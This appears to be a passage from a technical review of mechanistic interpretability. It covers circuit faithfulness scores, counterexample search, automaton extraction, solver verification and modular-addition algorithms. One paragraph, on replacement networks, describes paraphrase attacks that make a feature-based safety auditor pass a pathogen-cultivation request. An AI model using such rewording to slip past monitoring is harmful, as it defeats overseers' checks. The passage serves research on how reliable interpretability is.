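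An earlier study searched for this circuit by resampling but compared the results with the circuit for zero ablation, and all the search methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead compared the methods' results with the circuit for resampling, and adjusted two of the methods to test single connections. All three methods then found the circuit without error.

They also found that a trained network's circuit for indirect object identification, which scored 87% in Wang and colleagues' own test, scored above 100% or below 0% under other reasonable test choices, such as replacing single connections or using a different set of token positions. A researcher who had started with one of those choices might have found a different circuit.

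### When the worse circuit scores higher

If a score depends so much on the test, it may also put two circuits in the wrong order. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would usually preserve more of the behaviour. Each circuit received two scores:

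- F, the faithfulness score, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to those of the intact model on 100 prompts. Everything outside the circuit carries replacement signals.
- Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including the model's mistakes. Everything outside the circuit carries signals from other prompts.

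A pair is misranked if F ranks the circuit with the lower Q first. The study covers ten networks from InterpBench and four language-model tasks with published circuits: indirect object identification, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms. For the later-year task, Q counts valid answers instead of agreement with the model.

The first experiment involves no search method. Geng and colleagues took the known or published circuit for each task and replaced some of its parts, from a single one up to three quarters, with parts from outside it. They then compared the edited circuits with one another under resampling and found that F misranked some pairs in all fourteen tasks. The rates were 4.4–7.8% for the language models and 0.7–16.3% for InterpBench. With zeros instead of resampling, the rate for the task with years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse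 than chance.

The second experiment used circuits that four discovery methods had found. For the language models, the share of misranked pairs was:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
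| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column gives the average difference in Q between the two circuits in a misranked pair. Even with resampling, the most widely accepted replacement, 13.2–24.4% of pairs were misranked. Two other common versions of the faithfulness score, which compare the correct answer with the alternatives, misranked pairs at similar rates.

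However, the two circuits in a misranked pair are often nearly equal. For the edited circuits in language models, the median loss under resampling was one percentage point, or three answers out of 300 on a typical task. Some of these reversals may be due to the choice of prompts. In about one in nine, the loss was at least five points, which is too large to dismiss as an effect of prompt choice.

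The two scores also measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model slightly prefers "Mary", and two circuits try to reproduce this:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Distance from the model | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.52 | 0.48 | | |
| Circuit 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.002 | no |
| Circuit 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | yes |

The distance is the KL divergence, which Geng and colleagues also use, and it is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Circuit 1 scores better on F, and circuit 2 scores better on Q. Circuit 1 is worse for someone who wants to predict the model's answers, but not for someone who cares about its confidence. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ, and ask how much behaviour a researcher loses in practice by relying on F.

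### When the known mechanism loses

InterpBench allows a stricter check because one of the two circuits can be the known mechanism. On eight of the ten tasks, at least one edited circuit had a higher F than the known mechanism under resampling, despite a lower Q. But the edited circuits were almost as good, with average losses of no more than 0.34 points.

Zero ablation gave much worse results. On one task, 72% of the edited circuits scored higher than the known mechanism while reproducing 61 points less of the behaviour on average. This may be due to how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. Their training stops the idle parts from varying with the input, but these parts can still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on, and zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues had already found that idle parts seem to matter under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. These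 reversals are good evidence against zero ablation, but weaker evidence against faithfulness scores in general.

Q doesn't reliably identify the known mechanism either. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients had a higher average Q than the known mechanism, though by at most about 2.5 points. On the tenth, both scored 100%. Choosing the circuit with the highest Q would therefore often have meant choosing different connections from those built into the network. Geng and colleagues say that Q measures behaviour and can't identify a mechanism.

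### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues think the replacement signals cause many of the reversals. The parts inside a circuit keep computing, but on inputs they would never receive together in the intact model. A circuit may score well because it works on these unusual inputs rather than because it does what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that differed by at least 0.5 points in Q and were misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged, and recalculated F. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair and counted a selection as a success only if it put the pair in the right order on both sets of prompts.

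They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling, so a real activation from another prompt can still be the wrong input for a circuit. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where outside signals enter a part was enough. The typical successful selection at that level covered one receiving part and 17 connections.

This shows that the surrounding signals can affect which circuit wins, but it is less clear that they are the main cause of misranking. Fifty attempts give a close pair many chances to change order, so it would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. Under resampling, F and Q also come from the same kind of altered network, so the alteration alone can't explain why they disagree. Geng and colleagues also point out that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not have computed. They offer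 restoration as a way to diagnose the problem and leave open how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

A small lead in faithfulness is no reason to prefer one circuit over another for a program description. A researcher who wants to predict a model's answers should compare the answers directly on new prompts.

### What a pass is worth

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. A method might pass only because each variable has its own dimension, which makes the activations easy to read. RASP programs also output definite symbols, while many parts of a language model only make a word somewhat more or less likely. Compiled networks therefore don't test whether a method can explain components like the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Most importantly, a method's success on these networks is no evidence that a language model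 contains a short program, because compiled networks are deliberately built around one.

Failure is more informative than success, though not always conclusive. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a small, single-task network won't give faithful results in a large language model. This is reasonable for most methods, because a large model has many more circuits and they overlap. But the tiny gradients in InterpBench's networks show that a method can also fail because of how the test was made. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods may depend on properties that only real models have. For instance, Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate sparse autoencoders, which look for large numbers of overlapping features, because InterpBench's networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

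Known programs are most useful for checking the tests themselves. Shi and colleagues' strict tests rejected the circuit for indirect object identification but accepted both compiled circuits, so they don't reject everything. Compiled networks have no noise outside the circuit, though, and the tests might still reject any circuit when the rest of the network adds a little. Running the same tests on InterpBench, where the idle parts of the networks are noisier, would be a good way to find out.

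## Searching for counterexamples

Except in compiled networks, nobody knows the right program in advance, but a single input can still disprove a proposed program. Such inputs tend to be hard to notice in average scores, so some researchers search for them directly.

### Three comparisons

A counterexample is an input on which two things that should agree give different answers. A program description allows three such comparisons, and papers don't always make clear which one they tested:

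- program against network: does the program give the network's answer?
- network against task: does the network give the right answer?
- program against task: does the program give the right answer?

The prompts about Mary and John illustrate the difference:

| Right answer | Network | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | Mary | no counterexample of any kind |
| Mary | John | Mary | the program misses a mistake the network makes |
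| Mary | Mary | John | the program is wrong about the network and the task |
| Mary | John | John | the program predicts the network's mistake |

Only comparing the program's output with the network's, rather than with the correct answer, tests whether the program is faithful. If both wrongly answer "John", an accuracy score counts two errors, even though the program correctly predicted the network's output. If the two differ on an input in the domain, the program has a wrong step or leaves out something that matters. If they agree, the network may still use different steps, just as quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted list in different ways.

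Accuracy scores limit how often a program and a network can disagree. If the network is wrong on 1% of inputs and the program on 2%, they disagree on at most 3%. As with match accuracy, though, the fact that they rarely disagree doesn't mean that the program predicts the network's mistakes.

### Learning an automaton from a network

Building a program description from counterexamples predates work on transformer circuits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) applied the idea to recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and updates a vector, called the state, after each symbol. The networks in the paper gave a yes-or-no answer about each string, such as whether its brackets balance.

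The target program was a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every 1.

To find the automaton they used L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* puts two kinds of question to a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right, and if it isn't, the teacher has to supply a counterexample. According to *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), L* arrives at the smallest correct automaton in a time that grows polynomially with the size of that automaton and the total length of the counterexamples. In outline:

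```
repeat:
    ask about strings until the answers define an automaton A
    look for a string on which A and the teacher differ
    if there is none: return A
    use that string to add states to A
```

When a trained network is the teacher, answering a membership query only requires running the network on a string. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximated them with a second, rougher automaton, built from the network's state vectors by treating all vectors in the same region as one state. They looked for a string on which the two automata differed and ran the network on it. If L*'s automaton disagreed with the network, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, they split one of the rough automaton's regions and searched again.

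Every counterexample from this procedure is real, because the network itself has processed the string, so every state in the final automaton is there because some actual input required it. But the two automata can match each other and both differ from the network. In one experiment, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. In 36 of 54 experiments with small random languages, though, the method recovered exactly the language used for training.

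For a harder test they trained two networks to recognise balanced brackets with letters in between, and compared the guided search with a search through random strings. Agreement here means agreement with the network on its training strings:

| Network | Search | Deepest nesting in the automaton | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | guided | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | guided | 8 | 99.98% |
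| LSTM | random | 3 | 94.19% |

Random strings are a poor way to find counterexamples for a network trained to recognize balanced brackets. Almost none of them are balanced, so an automaton that rejects nearly everything agrees with the network on nearly all of them. In 400 seconds, the random search on the GRU, a common type of recurrent network, found two counterexamples. The guided search found ten, including an unbalanced string that the network accepted even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

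Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The guided search quickly found seven strings on which the current automaton and the network differed. The random search found nothing in 400 seconds beyond the one example that the researchers had given it. Since the answer for each string is yes or no, either the automaton or the network had to be wrong on each of the seven. The automaton was wrong on four. The network was wrong on the other three, `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, which it accepted even though they have no @. A search that compares a program with a network can therefore also find errors in the network, so the researcher has to check which of the two is wrong.

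Nothing comparable exists for large transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formally reduces decoder-only transformers to weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers, but it describes automata-based verification of practical language models as still elusive.

### Ranking inputs by disagreement

For a language model, a researcher can run a circuit and the full model on many prompts and sort the prompts by how much the outputs differ. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* does this for three published circuits. Its measure is the KL divergence:

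```
D = sum over all tokens t of  M(t) · log( M(t) / C(t) )
```

M(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and C(t) is the probability from the circuit alone, under resampling from a replacement prompt. If M(t) is close to 1 for one token, D is roughly the negative natural logarithm of C(t) for that token. A D of 5 then means that C(t) is about 1 in 150, and a D of 14.6 means that it is about 1 in 2 million.

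For each circuit, the researchers combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and computed D for all million pairs. In a separate run they used matched replacements, which differ from the prompt only in the details that the task depends on, such as the names:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
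| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst prompt for indirect object identification looks ordinary. Tiffany and Sean go to the house, and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top three predictions are "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the replacement prompt.

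The researchers noticed that many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and grouping the results by object supported this. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. That may be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because four of the ten worst pairs involve a basketball. Five of the ten also use the same replacement prompt, which suggests that the replacement contributes to the failure.

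In the documentation task, a small attention-only model has to name the next parameter of a Python function. Seven of the ten worst pairs share a replacement prompt that has `file` among its parameters. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is `file`, although that name isn't in the original prompt. The parts outside the circuit evidently carry information about parameter names that can override the circuit, so a complete account of the task would have to mention those parts.

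The circuit for choosing a later year held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Mean D still rose from 0.08 to 2.09 with unmatched replacements, so a large D doesn't always mean a different answer.

It is debatable whether unmatched replacements are fair, since the people who found these circuits tested them with matched replacements. But the three-step program for finding the right name doesn't mention the place or the object, so if it is complete, taking both from another sentence should not hurt the circuit's performance. Matched replacements also produce serious failures. In the worst matched pair the paper lists, Jacob gives Stephen a necklace, and the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

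These results all compare a circuit with a network, and none involves a program. They show that something outside the circuit matters on certain prompts, and a researcher can use those prompts to start looking for it.

### Checking every input

Small networks allow a more thorough search. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports a search for errors in Transformer Programs, which are networks that researchers can convert into Python code after training. The code describes the final network by design, so the search tests whether the code and the network do the task correctly.

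They began with a simple change to the scoring. Earlier work had reported token accuracy, the share of output tokens that are right. Lee and colleagues also reported sequence accuracy, which counts an answer only if all of its tokens are right:

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting occurrences (histogram) | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
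| Balanced brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a network gets each token right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets only 48% of seven-token answers completely right. Under the same assumption, an addition program that gets three quarters of the tokens right would get few seven-token sums completely right.

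Even 100% sequence accuracy on a test sample does not rule out errors on other inputs. To find such errors, the researchers translated the network and the task into logical constraints. They then used Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints, to search for an input on which the network's answer is wrong. Because the translation could contain mistakes, they ran the extracted Python code on every input Z3 proposed and counted the input only if the code gave a wrong answer.

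### Seven copies of 4

The histogram task is to label every value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The lists have one to seven values, drawn from six symbols. One program labelled every list in its test sample correctly, but the solver found that it fails on a list of seven 4s. The correct label is 7 at every position, but the program outputs 6.

This happens because the last step of the code picks the highest-scoring label from 1 to 6, even though an earlier step correctly counts seven 4s. The program takes its labels from the training data, which contained no list with seven equal values. If every value is equally likely, only one in 46,656 lists of seven has all values equal.

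This input is a counterexample to the claim that the program does the task, but not to the claim that it describes the network, because the program predicts and explains the network's mistake. Someone who had described the network in words, as counting how often each value occurs, would have been wrong about this input.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second network with the same architecture on all 335,922 possible lists. It failed on 42 of them: all six lists with seven equal values, and 36 of the 216 lists in which the most frequent value occurs six times. The label 6 was available to this network, so a missing label can't explain those 36 failures.

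A test sample could easily have missed all 42. For 10,000 lists drawn at random, the chance is

```
(1 − 42/335,922)^10,000 ≈ 0.29
```

So about 29% of such samples would have given this network a perfect score.

The researchers retrained the network from five random starting points, using many more lists in which one value occurs very often. All five new networks correctly labelled every one of the 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values from these six symbols. This result doesn't extend to lists of eight.

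Checking every input can be faster than using a solver. On a related task, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on lists of six values and didn't finish within eight hours on lists of seven. Running the program on all 279,936 lists of seven ruled them out. Each extra value multiplies the number of lists by six, so checking them all becomes impractical after a few more values.

### When the code is readable but the reason isn't

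Finding a failing input is easier than explaining it. A program for ranking values by frequency should turn 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 into 4, 3, 1, but it outputs 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second position and found a step that correctly counts four 4s. The last step multiplies this count by learned weights and adds the result to the score of each possible answer:

| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
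|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the right answer would have won narrowly. The trace explains this one error but not how the program ranks values in general, since the code has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. A new program, trained on data with more ties, answered 4, 1, 1 instead, again because a correct count pushed up the wrong answer.

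In the same study, a network for addition still used blends of several variables partway through training and got 90.50% of its answers completely right. The code extracted at that point got all the answer digits right only 14.16% of the time. The scoring rules differ slightly, but the code must have disagreed with the network on roughly three quarters of the problems. As with the Discrete Transformer, the code describes the hard version of the network rather than the soft one.

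### Putting a solver in the loop

A solver that returns counterexamples can also help write a program. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. Their example for balanced brackets comes down to four lines:

```
opened    = number of "[" so far
closed    = number of "]" so far
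violation = closed > opened
balanced  = no violation so far, and opened == closed
```

Their method starts with a specification written as a C-RASP program and searches for a shorter program that accepts the same strings. It makes small random changes to a candidate and keeps those that improve its score on a set of labelled examples. When a candidate fits all the examples, the method uses a model checker, a tool that tests a program against a stated property, to look for a string on which the candidate and the specification differ. If it finds one, it adds the string to the examples and resumes the search.

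For balanced brackets, 1,000 examples alone produced a program that was right on 99.5% of test strings. The loop with the model checker produced a program provably equivalent to the specification after 21 rounds. The loop succeeded on 15 of 18 languages within five minutes. It may not succeed on every language, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all C-RASP programs.

Jiang and colleagues check a program against a specification, without using a trained network. Their loop would suit program descriptions of networks if the network could serve as the specification, but the checker would then have to reason about the network's weights.

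In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) uses a solver to look for an input in a stated domain on which a circuit and a short symbolic program choose different answers. If no such input exists, the two are equivalent on that domain. Somani treats whether the circuit matches the full model as a separate question. A circuit optimised only to agree with a program may do the task in a way the model doesn't.

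The circuits for two tasks passed in a network with about 8,000 parameters. The tasks were choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket, and each had 128 inputs. In a network the size of GPT-2 small, circuits with few parts were nearly exact but kept failing on inputs outside the data used to find them. The only exact circuit for the bracket task kept all 144 attention heads, so it simplified the network very little.

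Somani therefore changed the network. The new version has no layer normalisation, uses simpler functions in its attention and MLPs, and replaces some attention heads with hand-restricted programs. A circuit of three connections in this network matched the program for quotation marks on all 1,280 prompts in the domain. The solver also returned a counterexample outside the domain. Somani built this network to be provable, so the proof is only weak evidence of what the original network does.

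One of the smaller experiments shows how comparing outputs can mislead. Somani replaced an attention head with a program, then retrained the network to recover its performance. The outputs soon matched almost perfectly, but the network had learned to perform well without relying on the program.

### Attacks on replacement networks

Researchers who study larger models often base their explanations on a replacement network, a simpler network that imitates part of the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream at some layer from a small number of active features. A transcoder reconstructs the output of an MLP in the same way. Researchers label each feature in plain English, based on the texts that activate it. An explanation built from these labels describes the replacement network, and it describes the model only to the extent that the two agree.

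Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, attacked such replacements by paraphrasing requests. In their example, a safety auditor who reads the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen would block the request. After a small change of wording, the leading features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

Researchers measured how many of the 20 most active features stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of features in both the original and paraphrased top 20 by the number in either. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.37 on average across layers, or about 11 shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average was 0.13, or between four and five shared features. The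 overlap also fell substantially in tests with four other models, though usually by less.

These figures don't show that the replacement is unfaithful, because the model may also have reacted to the new wording. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful replacement for such a model should change its features too. The overlap compares the replacement with itself on another input, but a test of faithfulness should compare it with the network.

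Ladner and Althoff make that comparison as well. They take a region of activations around a sentence, large enough to contain its paraphrases, and ask how far the replacement's output can be from the real output anywhere in the region. An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum gap by finding a point in the region where the gap is large. A verifier gives an upper bound by calculating a range that must contain every possible gap.

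On GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers. The attacks found larger gaps there too, so the verifier's rough calculations alone don't explain the rise. After Ladner and Althoff retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's bound in the training objective, the upper bound fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive every change within the region.

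The bounds apply to one layer at a time, and the regions are still too small for the bounds to be combined into a guarantee for the whole model. A region also contains activations that no real sentence produces, so the upper bound may be stricter than a user of the explanation needs. A replacement can also be close to the model everywhere and still lack a feature for something dangerous.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) obtains similar guarantees for circuits in image models. It connects the full network and the circuit to the same input and uses a verifier to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every image in a small neighbourhood. Circuits that other methods had found by testing sample images stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the image. The method works for images because a pixel can change by any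 small amount, whereas the smallest change to a sentence may be a whole word.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose the search finds nothing. What follows depends on how the researcher searched:

| Search without a counterexample | What follows |
|---|---|
| n random inputs | with 95% confidence, program and network differ on less than about 3/n of inputs drawn in the same way |
| every input in the domain | they agree on the whole domain |
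| proof by a solver | they agree on the whole domain, if the translation into logic is right |
| attack or guided search | this search found nothing |

The figure of 3/n comes from the chance of finding no disagreement. If the program and the network differ on a share p of inputs, the chance that they agree on all of n random inputs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is larger.

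If the pseudo-code and the network agree on 10,000 random inputs, the disagreement rate is probably below 0.03%. For the histogram lists, 0.03% is about 100 inputs, so the network with 42 errors is well below this limit. A researcher would need to test about 24,000 random lists to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those errors.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* uses the same reasoning for its worst cases. With 59 random pairs, there is a 95% chance that the largest divergence among them exceeds the 95th percentile of all pairs. This doesn't limit how large the divergences above that percentile can be.

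The bound also depends on which inputs are likely in the sample. Of the 335,922 histogram lists, 83% have seven values, and only 42 have one or two. A program that failed on every list of one or two values would have as many errors as the network above, and the same 29% chance of passing 10,000 random tests, but most people would consider it much worse. Testing short and long lists separately, along with any other group that a researcher has reason to suspect, addresses this problem. The network's 42 errors were all among the 222 lists with six or seven equal values, and testing 20 random lists from that group would have exposed an error 98% of the time.

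A guided search is more likely to find rare failures, but when it finds none, the result is harder to interpret because it comes with no error rate. The two-state automaton that passed the search by Weiss and colleagues is an example. A sensible check is to plant a few known errors in a copy of the program and see whether the search finds them. If it misses most of them, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

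### When a repair improves the program

Anyone can change the program to match the network on a counterexample by adding a line that handles that one input. Whether the change makes the program a better description of the network depends on how it affects the program's answers for other inputs.

Take the description "the network counts how often each value occurs", and the first histogram network, which outputs 6 for seven copies of 4. There are at least two repairs:

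```
Repair 1:  if the list is seven 4s, output 6; otherwise output the count
Repair 2:  output the count, but never more than 6
```

Both repairs agree with the network on the counterexample. Repair 1 predicts nothing else. Repair 2 also predicts the output for seven copies of any other value, and it points to a cause, the missing label, that a researcher can confirm in the code. Testing those other lists takes five more runs, and the repair has improved the program if the network gives the predicted outputs.

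Repairs are certain to end if the network behaves exactly like a small automaton. Each counterexample then reveals a distinction that the automaton needs. According to *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025), L* and related algorithms need a number of equivalence queries at most proportional to the number of states. The method took less than two seconds on each of seven standard test languages, the largest of which needs five states.

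The automaton for balanced brackets was the wrong form of program. Each counterexample led to a repair that handled one more level of nesting, and this could have continued forever, because no finite automaton can handle every depth. The C-RASP program handles all depths in four lines because it has counters. So when each repair looks like the one before, the program probably lacks a suitable variable, and adding it would replace all the repairs. But the bracket networks were not perfect, so a program with counters would still have mispredicted the unbalanced string that one of them accepted.

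The email network had no short description of either kind. After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to capture. They also found that long counterexamples often made an automaton grow quickly without improving it on other strings, so their search always returned the shortest counterexample available.

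Repairing a network by retraining it on its failures carries the same risk. Lee and colleagues tried this with sorting, where the original networks failed on an average of 11 out of 19,530 lists. With extra training examples that contained many equal values, all five retrained networks learned to sort lists of six equal values, but average failures rose to 48. The extra examples had apparently displaced others that the networks also needed. One of about 30 attempts with various mixtures of examples produced a network without errors.

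A researcher who repairs a program should therefore measure the disagreement rate before and after the repair on inputs that weren't used in it. Earlier agreements don't carry over, because the researcher has changed the program in response to the results, so the count of agreements used for the 3/n bound restarts from zero after every repair.

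## Proofs and competing explanations in small networks

In addition modulo 113, the count starts again at 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so anyone can run a network on all of them and check whether it is always right. It is harder to work out how the network gets its answers, and researchers have revised their explanation several times, both for this task and for a more general one.

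### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It soon memorised them, but learned to add the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out a program from the trained weights. It places each number on a circle and adds the two angles:

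```
for each frequency k in 14, 35, 41, 42, 52:
    w = 2πk / 113
    x = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)    # = cos(w(a + b))
    y = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)    # = sin(w(a + b))
    for each possible answer c:
        score[c] += x·cos(wc) + y·sin(wc)    # = cos(w(a + b − c))
output the c with the highest score
```

The comments are standard trigonometric identities. A 12-hour clock, with 30° per hour, shows how they work. To add 10 and 3, the program puts 10 at 300°, where the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87, and 3 at 90°, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1. Then x = 0.5 · 0 + 0.87 · 1 = 0.87 and y = −0.87 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. That point lies at 30°, which is one o'clock.

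For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every frequency adds 1 to the score. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by very little. For 100 + 20, with equal weight on each frequency, three of the scores are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
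| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 7 from 15, because eight steps at that frequency make almost one full turn. The other frequencies separate the two numbers.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. The matrix that converts MLP activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. The formula in the last comment, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% seems to be noise for this task.

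The program also helped explain the delay in learning. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance throughout training with only the five frequencies left in its logits. This score began to improve thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped, so the network had been building the mechanism while it still seemed only to have memorised the training pairs.

### A second program for the same task

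The lines for x and y multiply functions of a by functions of b, which attention can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59, but fixed the attention in some of them so that it was the same for every input. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and added correctly. Zhong and colleagues called the program of Nanda and colleagues the Clock and proposed another, the Pizza, which takes the average of the two points and needs only absolute values:

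```
x = |cos(wa) + cos(wb)| / 2 − |sin(wa) + sin(wb)| / 2
y = the same calculation, with both angles reduced by 45°
```

The rest of the program is the same. For each frequency, the Pizza's score is approximately the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On an ordinary clock, with a single frequency, the right answer gets these scores:

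| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

The two programs therefore give the same answers with different confidence, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell them apart. They reduced the embeddings of a fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy also fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Clock formula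 reached 75% in the fixed-attention network only because it shares a factor with the Pizza formula, so explaining that much of the variance does not show that a formula is right.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. As attention became stronger, the networks they trained changed fairly sharply from mostly using the Pizza to mostly using the Clock. Some networks may combine the two, and many fit neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

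### A template that covers both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

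This can't work exactly for 113, because 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers to which a neuron responds similarly. For a neuron with frequency 14, the numbers 7, 15 and 23 are close together, because each step of 8 is almost a full turn. A neuron with another frequency groups the numbers differently. The right answer is the one that belongs to the active group at every frequency.

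They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. By their bound, four randomly chosen frequencies for modulus 113 have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than 10% of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fitted waves in networks with up to four layers, the networks usually kept full accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first.

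The template is good evidence that these networks have something in common. But it covers both programs because it leaves out the step in which they differ, so predicting a network's confidence still requires knowing which program it runs. For example, the template alone can't be used to predict that a Pizza network will have lower confidence on 10 + 3 than on 12 + 1.

### Two programs for shuffling cards

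Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third and a way to undo each member. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, which mathematicians call S₅. To combine shuffles a and b, we do b first and then a, because the order can change the result. There are 14,400 ordered pairs.

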